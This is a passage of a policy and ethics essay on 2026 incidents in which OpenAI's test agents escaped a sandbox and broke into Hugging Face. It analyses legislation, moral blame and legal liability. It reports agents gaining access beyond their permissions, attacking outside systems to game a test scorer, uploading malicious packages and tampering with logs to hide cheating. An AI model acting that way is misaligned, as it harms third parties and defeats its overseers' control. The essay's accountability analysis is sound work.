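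Anthropic has a clear interest in this design because it had to withdraw two models in June on the administration's orders, but that doesn't make the protection a bad idea. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The bill's power to halt a model would have been hard to use against any of the escapes so far. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading labs has caused damage on the required scale, although the bill would let a judge act on a foreseeable risk.

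Neither a judge nor a Cabinet secretary could act fast enough to stop an escape that spreads within hours, as the July one did. The government's power to halt a model is more useful for keeping a developer from restarting a dangerous activity, and the developer still needs its own way to stop a run.

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to have a way to shut down their AI systems. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's July admission of a breach, but the bill might not cover a similar one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) reports that it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

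### State laws and the new Congress

Congress could also weaken existing duties by passing a federal law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override some state rules on frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that if Congress overrides state laws before federal officials have working tests and qualified assessors, developers could face no effective rules in the meantime. Under the July text, large developers would have had at least a year to publish their frameworks.

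Lawmakers have since moved away from that approach. Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws, and neither the MONITOR Act nor the SAFE AI Act would displace stronger ones. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not signed on to the revision. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump, who prefers voluntary commitments, can still veto the bills they pass.

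### Would approval rules do more harm than good?

Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors, and withstand months of waiting, more easily than small ones. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* makes this objection to OpenAI's call for mandatory testing, and adds that such testing could keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that its duties fall on a handful of companies. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, said the act would leave start-ups alone.

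This reply is convincing for a small company that builds products on someone else's model, but less so for a challenger about to cross the threshold, which would take on new costs just as it began to compete with the leaders. Governments could reduce this problem by paying for the tests. They have less reason to waive the tests, because an agent from a small developer can do as much damage as one from OpenAI.

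Approval could also slow defenders. Under Trump's voluntary order, the government can examine a model for up to 30 days before even trusted partners receive it. If attackers already have a comparable model, a hospital loses up to a month it could have used to find and fix its own weaknesses. A regulator could avoid much of this loss by letting selected defenders use the model under supervision during the review. Emergency powers like those in the FRONTIER Act cause less delay, because ordinary releases need no permission, but they leave more dangers undiscovered.

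Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the administration could use government involvement in early access against companies it is in conflict with, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's disputes with the Trump administration make that a realistic concern. Published standards, time limits and court review help limit that risk, but the informal system the federal government used in June had few such protections.

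The remaining objection is that strict rules would send AI development abroad or let China take the lead. Representative Sam Liccardo told a conference in September that this is the argument he hears against safety rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). He concludes that safety policy has to include work with China, and he plans a bill that would let American labs and universities develop shared tests and verification methods with Chinese counterparts.

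The FRONTIER Act would cover developers operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", so a company that moved abroad from California but kept its American customers would probably still have to comply. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Schiff treats competitive pressure as a reason to legislate. A common rule would ease that pressure among companies that need the American market, but would not bind a Chinese developer that sells only in China.

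## Who is to blame for harm that nobody instructed?

No American law required OpenAI to prove that its containment worked before it restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but people can deserve blame for things the law allows. It is hard to say who deserves it here, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Staff gave them hacking tasks on a network that was supposed to be closed, and the agents chose the victim and found the way in.

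### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be to blame for harm that nobody instructed. He started from the common view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.

When an ordinary object causes harm, somebody usually meets this condition. If a man lights a candle and burns down his house, he is responsible, because he knew how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user has reason to plan for that.

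Matthias thought that machines that learn could cause harm for which neither the manufacturer nor the user is to blame. He imagined a robot pet that discovers that galloping saves its battery, gallops around the flat and injures a child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents never told it to. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so Matthias doesn't treat them as mere product flaws. He concluded that it would be unjust to blame people for acts they could not control. When an accident is nobody's fault, society shares the cost, for example through insurance.

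Much of this fits the July breach. OpenAI's agents got out through flaws that neither the company nor its software supplier knew about, and they took thousands of actions without waiting for anyone's approval. Probably nobody controlled the particular commands that ran on Hugging Face's servers.

But OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests, and on 27 June they decided not to. Matthias also assumes that society cannot do without learning machines. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available and patients might otherwise get no diagnosis. By contrast, OpenAI could have run its tests a few weeks later with a monitor switched on.

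### Blame for an earlier decision

OpenAI's staff could deserve blame for how they chose to run the agents, even if nobody could control what the agents did next. Similarly, people blame a drunk driver for deciding to drive, even if he was unable to brake in time when a child stepped into the road.

Matthias touches on this reply in a footnote, where he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a self-adjusting lift without a proper warning of its dangers, but calls this "a different point". In another footnote he says that statistics about how well lifts perform are no guarantee against errors, and so don't answer the question of responsibility. But the drunk driver also has only statistics to go on, and his decision is wrong because he takes a high risk for a poor reason.

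A developer deserves blame for running a learning system only if the risk was unreasonable given what people knew or should have known. Similarly, nobody blames a careful driver just because driving is risky. OpenAI had a good reason to measure its models' hacking ability, but no comparable reason to leave off a monitor it was already using elsewhere.

People can also accept responsibility in advance. A ship's captain has to answer for a grounding that happens while he is asleep, because that comes with the job. A developer could name someone who agrees, before each test, to answer for whatever the agents do. That person would have to explain any harm and help repair it but, like the captain, wouldn't deserve resentment if they had done everything right.

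Outsiders can rarely tell who has accepted such a role at an AI company. Few leading labs have published a plan for shutting down a model that resists human control, according to Guidelight AI Standards research described in SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026).

### What could OpenAI have foreseen?

Nobody could have predicted the agents' exact route to Hugging Face, or that many of them would go there to learn how an automated scorer worked. That matters less if blame requires only general foresight. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) argues that an executive can be to blame for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake, because some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them and take precautions.

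By the summer of 2026, cheating on tests was common among AI agents. OpenAI traces the problem back a decade, to a boat-racing program that kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the course. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies in which agents acted against people's intentions. Mowshowitz writes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that OpenAI "had been repeatedly warned that such incidents were coming".

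This reasoning is risky because almost anything is foreseeable if described vaguely enough. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that, in law, foreseeing AI failures as a class can help establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't show how to divide fault among several parties. A reasonable test is whether the forecast would have given staff a reason to act differently. "Agents in our hacking tests look for ways onto the internet" passes because it is a reason to watch the tests and disconnect them, whereas "Software sometimes goes wrong" suggests no particular action.

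OpenAI had evidence for that second forecast by late May, when one of its teams saw agents online. More warnings from May came to light later. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May, apparently to look for weaknesses. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the activity a "clear warning sign" in The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. In September, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public store of software packages, in May. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that the agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages.

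There is no public evidence that OpenAI's staff recognised either of these attacks at the time. Failing to look for a danger can also deserve blame, though usually less than seeing it and carrying on. The easier it was to look, the more blame the failure deserves. Anthropic took only two days to find its first three break-ins, and in September it disclosed a fourth from January.

The warnings from May make ignorance a poor excuse for OpenAI as a whole, although it may still excuse particular people. Without those warnings, the main complaint against the company would be the missing monitor, and the escape itself might look like bad luck.

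Some allowance for hindsight is fair. The alert of 27 June concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network, and nothing published suggests that the responders knew of any harm to outsiders. The danger was clearer by 7 July, because staff had just found that agents had gained administrator powers over a service meant to help contain them. Whoever approved the restart knowing this, and without a monitor on the tests, probably deserves more blame than anyone who missed a warning sign in May.

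### Too many people to blame

The late-May observation, the June alert and the July restart may have involved different people, none of whom knew everything. When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result, a difficulty Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

Thompson would ask whether each person helped to cause the harm, by action or omission, and whether they acted under compulsion or in ignorance. Thompson rejects two common responses, blaming the person at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, as distortions. A leader who publicly "takes responsibility" often suffers little, and people then stop looking for anyone else who was responsible. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members, including any who objected, as equally guilty or equally excused.

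Describing the failure narrowly makes it easier to assign blame. It is probably possible to identify who decided to leave the tests unmonitored, though there may be no good answer to who caused the Hugging Face breach.

Thompson criticises the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for avoiding the question of who was responsible. The commission blamed a "failure of imagination" and wrote that "information was not shared", which doesn't help anyone work out whose job needs to change. Similarly, OpenAI's technical report gives the date the hacking tests resumed but not who approved the restart, and the outside review did not cover such decisions.

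Suppose harm occurs only because one employee leaves a monitor off, another dismisses an alert and a third approves a restart. Any one of them could have prevented the harm, so it is a weak defence for each to say, truthfully, that it also required the other two mistakes. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, likewise consider it "too quick" to conclude that individuals' responsibility falls short when people act together. Thompson accepts that individuals' responsibility may not account for all of the harm, because the harm an organisation does can be far greater than the sum of its members' faults.

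Executives decide how much to spend on safeguards and who reports to whom. They would be more to blame if they had refused a request to monitor the tests, and less to blame if staff had broken a clear rule set by executives. The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know what the agents' messages meant, which may excuse them, but it is a poor excuse for whoever designed a system in which the warning didn't reach those leaders.

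**Researchers** set up the tests and trained the models. After the breach, OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits systems during one training run, and that the training had then reinforced this behaviour. Researchers deserve a good deal of blame if they noticed the trend and kept going, but less if it was visible only in a later review. How much blame the team that saw agents online in May deserves depends partly on whether they warned anyone with the power to act.

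**Security staff** had the clearest chance to stop the agents, on 27 June. An on-call engineer who understood the danger and had the authority to stop the test would bear a large share of the blame, but one who had no clear rule to follow and expected trouble for interrupting research would bear less. OpenAI's newer rules on who can stop or restart a run are close to Thompson's remedy, which is to appoint particular people to oversee an organisation's weak points so that everyone knows whom to blame next time.

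### Suppliers, victims and outside testers

The agents escaped through software made by JFrog, a company that had no part in the tests. OpenAI told JFrog about one flaw on 6 July, and two days later the agents exploited another nobody knew about. A supplier deserves more blame if it hides a flaw, is slow to fix it or promises protection its product can't provide. JFrog's software is designed to distribute software packages, and OpenAI chose to rely on it as part of the barrier around agents it had asked to hack.

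Once a flaw is public and a fix exists, most of the blame moves to whoever hasn't installed the fix. On 19 July, agents took over one of OpenAI's machines through a flaw that was already public.

Hugging Face's servers had flaws, and some of its users' passwords were in a public dataset. A thief who takes an unlocked bicycle is no less guilty because the owner was careless. But the bicycle's owner risked only their own property, while Hugging Face looks after other people's data. Its customers would have a fair complaint if it had ignored a known weakness. However, the agents used new flaws, and the company caught the intrusion itself, so its share of the blame is small at most.

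No outside tester ran the July tests, but in the cases at Anthropic and Meta, the contractor Irregular supplied test environments that were open to the internet. Its share of the blame depends on what it had agreed to check. If it confirmed that the environments were closed, its customers had some reason to rely on its word. If they never asked, they share the blame, because a developer that hires a tester still chooses to run its own model in the tester's environment. A tester would deserve considerably more blame if it learned of such a mistake from one customer and failed to warn the others.

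### Can anyone blame the agents?

Some of the agents' records read like the thoughts of a person who knows they are doing wrong. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but kept its goal in mind. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that agents also tried to tamper with logs to make their cheating look legitimate. Other agents refused to take part, and some rejected a plan to email the owner of a dataset and ask for access. Knowing that an act is wrong and then hiding it would be strong grounds for blaming a person.

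It is much less clear that blaming the model makes sense. People usually blame someone who can understand the complaint and feel sorry, and a model's written reasoning about ethics doesn't prove that it can do either. It is also hard to say what would be guilty. Some copies of the same model could attack while others refuse, so condemning the model would condemn the copies that refused too. OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, but that resembles recalling a dangerous product more than punishing a wrongdoer.

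Even if the agents were guilty, that wouldn't reduce the guilt of anyone at OpenAI. A night watchman who leaves the gate open isn't excused by the burglar's guilt. OpenAI also shaped the agents' behaviour through training, so it shares the blame for what they did, even if it didn't realise what its rewards were teaching them. Mowshowitz considers the failure of alignment more important than the weak sandbox or the lack of supervision. If he is right, responsibility still falls on the people who trained the model.

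### Should employees leave?

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and called on other staff to rethink their work. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

Coxon accepts that the companies' safety work is real but thinks it is inadequate given the pressure they are under, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that a company in a race would eventually have to cut corners. He wrote that his colleagues at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, as quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*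 (2026).

A month later, Bengio urged people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. He admits he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and suspects others are doing the same. He thinks safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main goal. He has an interest in people taking his advice, because LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI meant to be safe by design, is hiring.

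Bengio concedes that employees have real reasons to stay, because they have far more information and resources than the public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed even though he publicly agreed with Coxon and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

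The case for a safety researcher staying at an AI company depends on what would happen if she left. Suppose, for illustration, that the company has a 10% chance of a serious escape next year. She would cut it to 8% and her replacement would cut it to 9%, so her staying lowers the risk by one percentage point, not two. If her reputation also helps the company recruit engineers and build a more dangerous model sooner, and this adds 1.5 points to the risk, she would reduce the risk by leaving.

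This argument applies to people who make systems safer. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so he could not easily have claimed that he was reducing harm by staying. If the company replaced him, his departure did little to slow it down, but his resignation post had more than 115 million views, and senior colleagues publicly agreed with it.

Benton's choice was harder because he worked on safety. He describes colleagues who fear being replaced by less conscientious people if they stop, and taking part in enormous harm if they continue. He joined METR to assess the companies from outside. That option partly depends on other people staying, since outside assessors need insiders to show them the records and explain what is missing.

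Staying therefore seems defensible for safety staff who can see the dangerous work, object to it and sometimes stop it. They can guard against the self-deception Bengio describes by deciding in advance what would make them resign, such as a manager restarting a dangerous test over their objections. An employee who stays to prevent harm also takes on a duty to use the position for that purpose. OpenAI's on-call staff were well placed to prevent the July breach, but they advised that the test could continue.

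## Who is legally liable today?

No court has yet ruled on who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers, so any account of how existing law applies to the July breach is a prediction. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), Clyde & Co expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control AI systems. But each of the obvious claims against OpenAI has a weakness. Computer-crime law requires intent, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. Negligence law doesn't require intent, but victims who have lost only money often can't recover damages under it. Product liability covers what a company has put on the market, and OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage.

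### The lawsuits so far

Hugging Face has the most direct claim but has not sued. Its chief executive, Delangue, told CNN that cooperation mattered more than confrontation and that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish to fight a leading AI developer in court, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia buys AI platform Hugging Face from OpenAI*. The sale would not normally cancel a claim, but Nvidia may be even less willing to sue a large AI developer because such companies are among its biggest customers.

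Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. The group says OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law and wants a court to order the company to keep its agents out of other people's systems, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

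The anti-hacking law lets only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data sue, and LASST knows of no AI agent that has hacked it. It therefore relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property through an unlawful or unfair business practice. LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the hack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in 2023, when a doctors' association had spent staff time countering an insurer's policy, but that policy directly affected the association's members. If educating the public about an event is enough, a campaign group could sue over almost anything it campaigns about.

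California can sue without having lost anything, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, did so on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had made only 27 such incidents public, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. These incidents were not necessarily break-ins, since a developer can lose control of an agent without the agent hacking anyone.

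The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. It could win this claim even if nobody at OpenAI is liable for what the agents did. Its other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Governments have used it against polluters and makers of lead paint. OpenAI can answer that the July breach mainly harmed one company. The state will point to the other incidents and to the danger for anyone with an internet connection.

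California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, or about $88 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalties would go to public funds, so they would not cover Hugging Face's repairs.

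By early December nobody had announced a criminal charge against OpenAI or a settlement with Hugging Face.

### Did anyone commit a crime?

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A person who did what the agents did in July would probably have broken this law, as Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes. But a court cannot convict a model, and OpenAI's staff intended the agents to stay in the sandbox.

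*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests a way around this. One provision of the CFAA covers damage caused recklessly, and a prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to switch off the safeguards on a highly capable hacking model and run it with even a restricted link to the internet.

The provision is hard to apply here because the access must be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. A manager who carelessly risks an escape has not intended to enter Hugging Face's servers. A prosecutor would have a much better case with evidence that someone at OpenAI knew the agents were entering other people's systems and let them continue, or deliberately avoided finding out. LASST faces a similar requirement under California law. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that LASST alleges OpenAI knew its agents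 were running amok before the attack. An OpenAI team saw agents online in late May, but nothing published shows that staff knew about the July attack while it was happening.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The executive order may affect which cases prosecutors choose, but it cannot remove the need to prove intent.

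Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 raises much the same problem. Its basic offence requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the law for companies that negligently or recklessly release a system that later causes harm. Another section covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but the person must still know that what they are doing is unauthorised.

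### The Morris worm

The security expert Bruce Schneier asked on his blog why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how the breach differed from the Morris worm of 1988, "also an experiment that escaped the lab".

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a program meant to spread quietly from computer to computer, but it copied itself far more often than he had planned and crashed machines across the United States. It infected about 10% of the computers then on the internet, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and the judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. Morris appealed, arguing that prosecutors should have had to prove that he meant to cause damage. In 1991 the appeal court held that they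 only had to prove that he meant to access computers without authorisation.

This ruling would help a prosecutor in some ways. The prosecutor would not need to prove that OpenAI intended any damage, and probably would not need to prove that it chose Hugging Face as the target, since Morris did not choose each machine his worm infected.

But Morris deliberately released his worm so that it would enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI put its agents in a sandbox meant to prevent that. The two cases would be much more alike if Morris had kept his worm on a closed test network and it had escaped on its own. He might then have had a good defence.

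Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 case in which a court let owners pursue a CFAA claim against Porsche over a software update that damaged their cars. Porsche sent the update intentionally, though it may not have wanted the damage.

Schneier adds that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. He is probably right, and prosecutors might have investigated sooner, but they would still have had to prove that someone intended the access.

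### Can Hugging Face sue under the CFAA?

The CFAA also lets victims sue for compensation, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Those losses include the cost of investigating an attack and restoring systems, which is most of what Hugging Face had to pay for. However, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI violated the CFAA, so it would face the same difficulty proving intent as a prosecutor would. Congress also barred victims from using this part of the law to sue over negligently designed software.

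If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, Hugging Face would have had an easier option. An employer generally has to pay for harm that its staff cause in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that AI models are not employees, so this rule doesn't apply. He compares it to a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival, according to seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*

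The July agents were more like the rough bouncer, because they were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them. Yao thinks courts should borrow from the employment rule when AI agents stray from their task. Until a court does, Hugging Face would need to show that OpenAI itself was at fault.

### Did OpenAI owe Hugging Face reasonable care?

Negligence is probably Hugging Face's best claim against OpenAI. Zick (2026) argues in *When AI Becomes The Hacker* that negligence may fit better than computer-crime law, because OpenAI deliberately switched off safeguards and ran hacking models in an environment that didn't contain them. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

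The duty of care is the easiest part to establish. California law, which would probably apply because OpenAI is based in San Francisco, generally requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others through their own conduct. A victim doesn't need a contract with whoever injured them, just as a pedestrian doesn't need one with a driver.

When California courts decide whether a duty exists, they ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so the exact route the agents took matters little. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it would find it hard to argue that one was unforeseeable.

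### How much care is reasonable?

In 1944 a barge with nobody aboard broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. An appeal court had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. Judge Learned Hand answered in 1947 with what lawyers now call the Hand formula. A person should take a precaution if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L:

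B < P × L

Most precautions only reduce the chance of an accident, so P is best read as the reduction in probability that the precaution brings.

In an invented example, a hacking test uses $2 million worth of computing power, and monitoring adds 20%, or $400,000. A break-in would cost outsiders $20 million, and monitoring would prevent four out of five break-ins.

| What the developer knows | Chance of a break-in without the monitor | Average loss the monitor prevents | Is it negligent to leave the monitor off? |
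|---|---|---|---|
| No agent has ever escaped | 1% | $160,000 | No |
| Agents have already escaped once | 5% | $800,000 | Yes |

The monitor costs the same in both cases, but the warning makes a break-in look more likely. With these figures, the developer should switch on the monitor once the chance of a break-in is above 2.5%. The warnings of May and June would count against OpenAI in court in the same way. A careful company would have seen a higher risk after them, so precautions that might have seemed excessive in April could have been a legal duty by July.

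The loss in the formula includes other people's losses. Zick quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who calls a test that imposes costs on third parties "a classic externality", meaning a cost that the person who causes it doesn't pay.

Courts rarely do such calculations. A California jury would hear evidence about the risk and decide how a reasonably careful company would have acted. OpenAI could point out that it had isolated the tests and that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. It could also say that other developers had similar problems. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI responded to the state's suit by saying it was being singled out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified.

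An industry's common practice is useful evidence of which precautions are reasonable, but it isn't conclusive. In 1932 Hand ruled on a case in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most tug owners hadn't installed radios either, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI is in a weaker position than the tug owners were, because it already used monitoring on many of its own training runs.

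Hugging Face could not prove negligence simply by pointing to the safeguards that OpenAI added after the breach. California courts exclude this kind of evidence because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix a danger. Hugging Face would do better to rely on the alert of 27 June, the restart of 7 July and the monitoring OpenAI already had. It could probably also quote OpenAI's admission that it should have responded earlier.

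Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, the risks they considered and who approved it. Such a record would help a developer that had good reasons for its decision, but it would be very damaging if it showed that staff understood the danger and went ahead anyway. A lawsuit would let Hugging Face demand OpenAI's internal records, including those on who approved the restart. The attorney general's complaint says OpenAI has so far answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

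### Would more care have prevented the breach?

Hugging Face would also have to show that there was a more than 50% chance the attack would not have happened if OpenAI had been careful.

It is uncertain whether the missing monitor would have prevented the attack. Suppose it had a 90% chance of raising the alarm in time, but staff had only a 50% chance of acting on the alarm. The monitor would then have had a 45% chance of preventing the attack (0.9 × 0.5), and this part of the claim would fail. If staff had a 70% chance of acting, the figure would be 63% and this part would succeed.

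OpenAI could even point out that its staff received an alert in June and let the test continue. A court might well reject this argument, because it amounts to saying that OpenAI would have been careless anyway.

The restart on 7 July is more closely connected to the attack, which began two days later. If the tests had stayed off, those agents could not have attacked anyone that week. But OpenAI could reply that even a careful company would have restarted the tests eventually, and that the agents would then have found the same unknown flaw. To answer this, Hugging Face would need to explain what a careful restart would have involved, such as monitoring the agents or disconnecting the network completely.

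The law also requires a reasonably close connection between the harm and the danger that made the conduct careless. Yao warns that this requirement can become a fiction in AI cases, with courts calling a harm foreseeable only after it has happened. That worry is serious when an agent that books flights ruins a stranger's business, but much less serious here, because the most obvious danger of running hacking agents is that they will break into other people's systems.

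### When the victim has lost only money

Hugging Face's biggest legal problem may be the kind of loss it suffered. In general, people can recover in negligence for injuries and damaged property, and for financial losses that follow from them, but not for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Local businesses had lost their customers when thousands of residents moved out. The court rejected the businesses' claims because the leak hadn't damaged their property and the court saw no workable way to decide which of the many people who had lost money should be paid.

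OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's losses were also purely financial. Hugging Face had to pay for the clean-up, but no machine was physically broken. Hugging Face would answer that agents had taken control of its servers and altered a private code repository, so its property was damaged and the other costs followed from that. Courts haven't settled how far to treat compromised software or data as damaged property. Still, Hugging Face has a better claim than the businesses near the gas leak, because the agents entered its own systems.

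Its users would have more trouble. Replacing their access tokens took time but damaged nothing they owned. More than 18 million people use the site, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia to spend billions on Hugging Face*. If each of them could claim $20 for the inconvenience, OpenAI would owe more than $360 million, the kind of open-ended liability the rule is meant to prevent.

California makes an exception when the defendant and the victim have a special relationship, for example when a building contractor's delay keeps a restaurant closed. The exception fits the breach poorly because OpenAI's test was never supposed to affect Hugging Face. OpenAI was also a customer of Hugging Face, so their contract might give Hugging Face another claim or limit how much it can recover.

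The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers the costs of cleaning up after a hack, but it requires intent. Negligence law doesn't, but it may not cover those costs.

### Is an unreleased model a product?

Under product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. In California this rule protects bystanders as well as buyers, so it wouldn't matter that Hugging Face had not bought the model. But the rule applies to products that a company has put on the market, and OpenAI had not sold or supplied its research model to anyone.

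Hugging Face could argue that the reasons for the rule still apply. OpenAI tests its models to sell them, and it can absorb the cost of an accident more easily than most victims. A court would have to extend the law to accept this argument.

One of the models in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public, which gives Hugging Face a slightly better argument. But the copies that took part in the attack ran without their usual safeguards, and no customer received them. If a car company removed the brakes from one of its cars for a test and the car hit someone, the natural claim would be that the test was careless, even if the same model was on sale.

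Several current lawsuits treat ChatGPT as a product. Florida is suing OpenAI for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a single week to get GPT-4o to market. These cases may help settle whether a chatbot counts as a product or a service. But they concern publicly available systems, so even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would not show that a model in a private test is a product.

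The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, as molodetz.nl's *Legal and Accountability Voids* notes. Under the new rules, victims must show that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

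The directive would not have helped Hugging Face. It covers only products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the breach happened in July. It also compensates only individuals, so a company cannot claim. Even an individual cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes, or for the loss of data used for professional purposes.

Suppose that in 2027 an agent sold in the EU has a defect that causes it to delete files from strangers' computers. A family that lost its holiday photos could claim the cost of recovering them. A dental clinic that lost its appointment records could not, though a patient whose health suffered because of the missing records might be able to claim for that harm. The clinic would have to rely on its country's negligence law or a similar law. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed AI Liability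 Directive that would have made such claims easier to prove.

The directive is harder to apply to a model that its developer uses only internally. Its phrase "put into service" can include a product's first commercial use in the EU, even if nobody has sold it. Internal deployment in a European office might therefore count, but a test in an American research lab probably wouldn't.

### Can a developer blame the AI?

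In a California civil case, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that its agents caused the harm on their own. AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026, bars that defense for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. The law doesn't require the system to be on sale, so it should also cover unreleased models.

LASST wrote in its lawsuit that AI developers can't escape the consequences of unsafe actions by claiming that "an AI did it", according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

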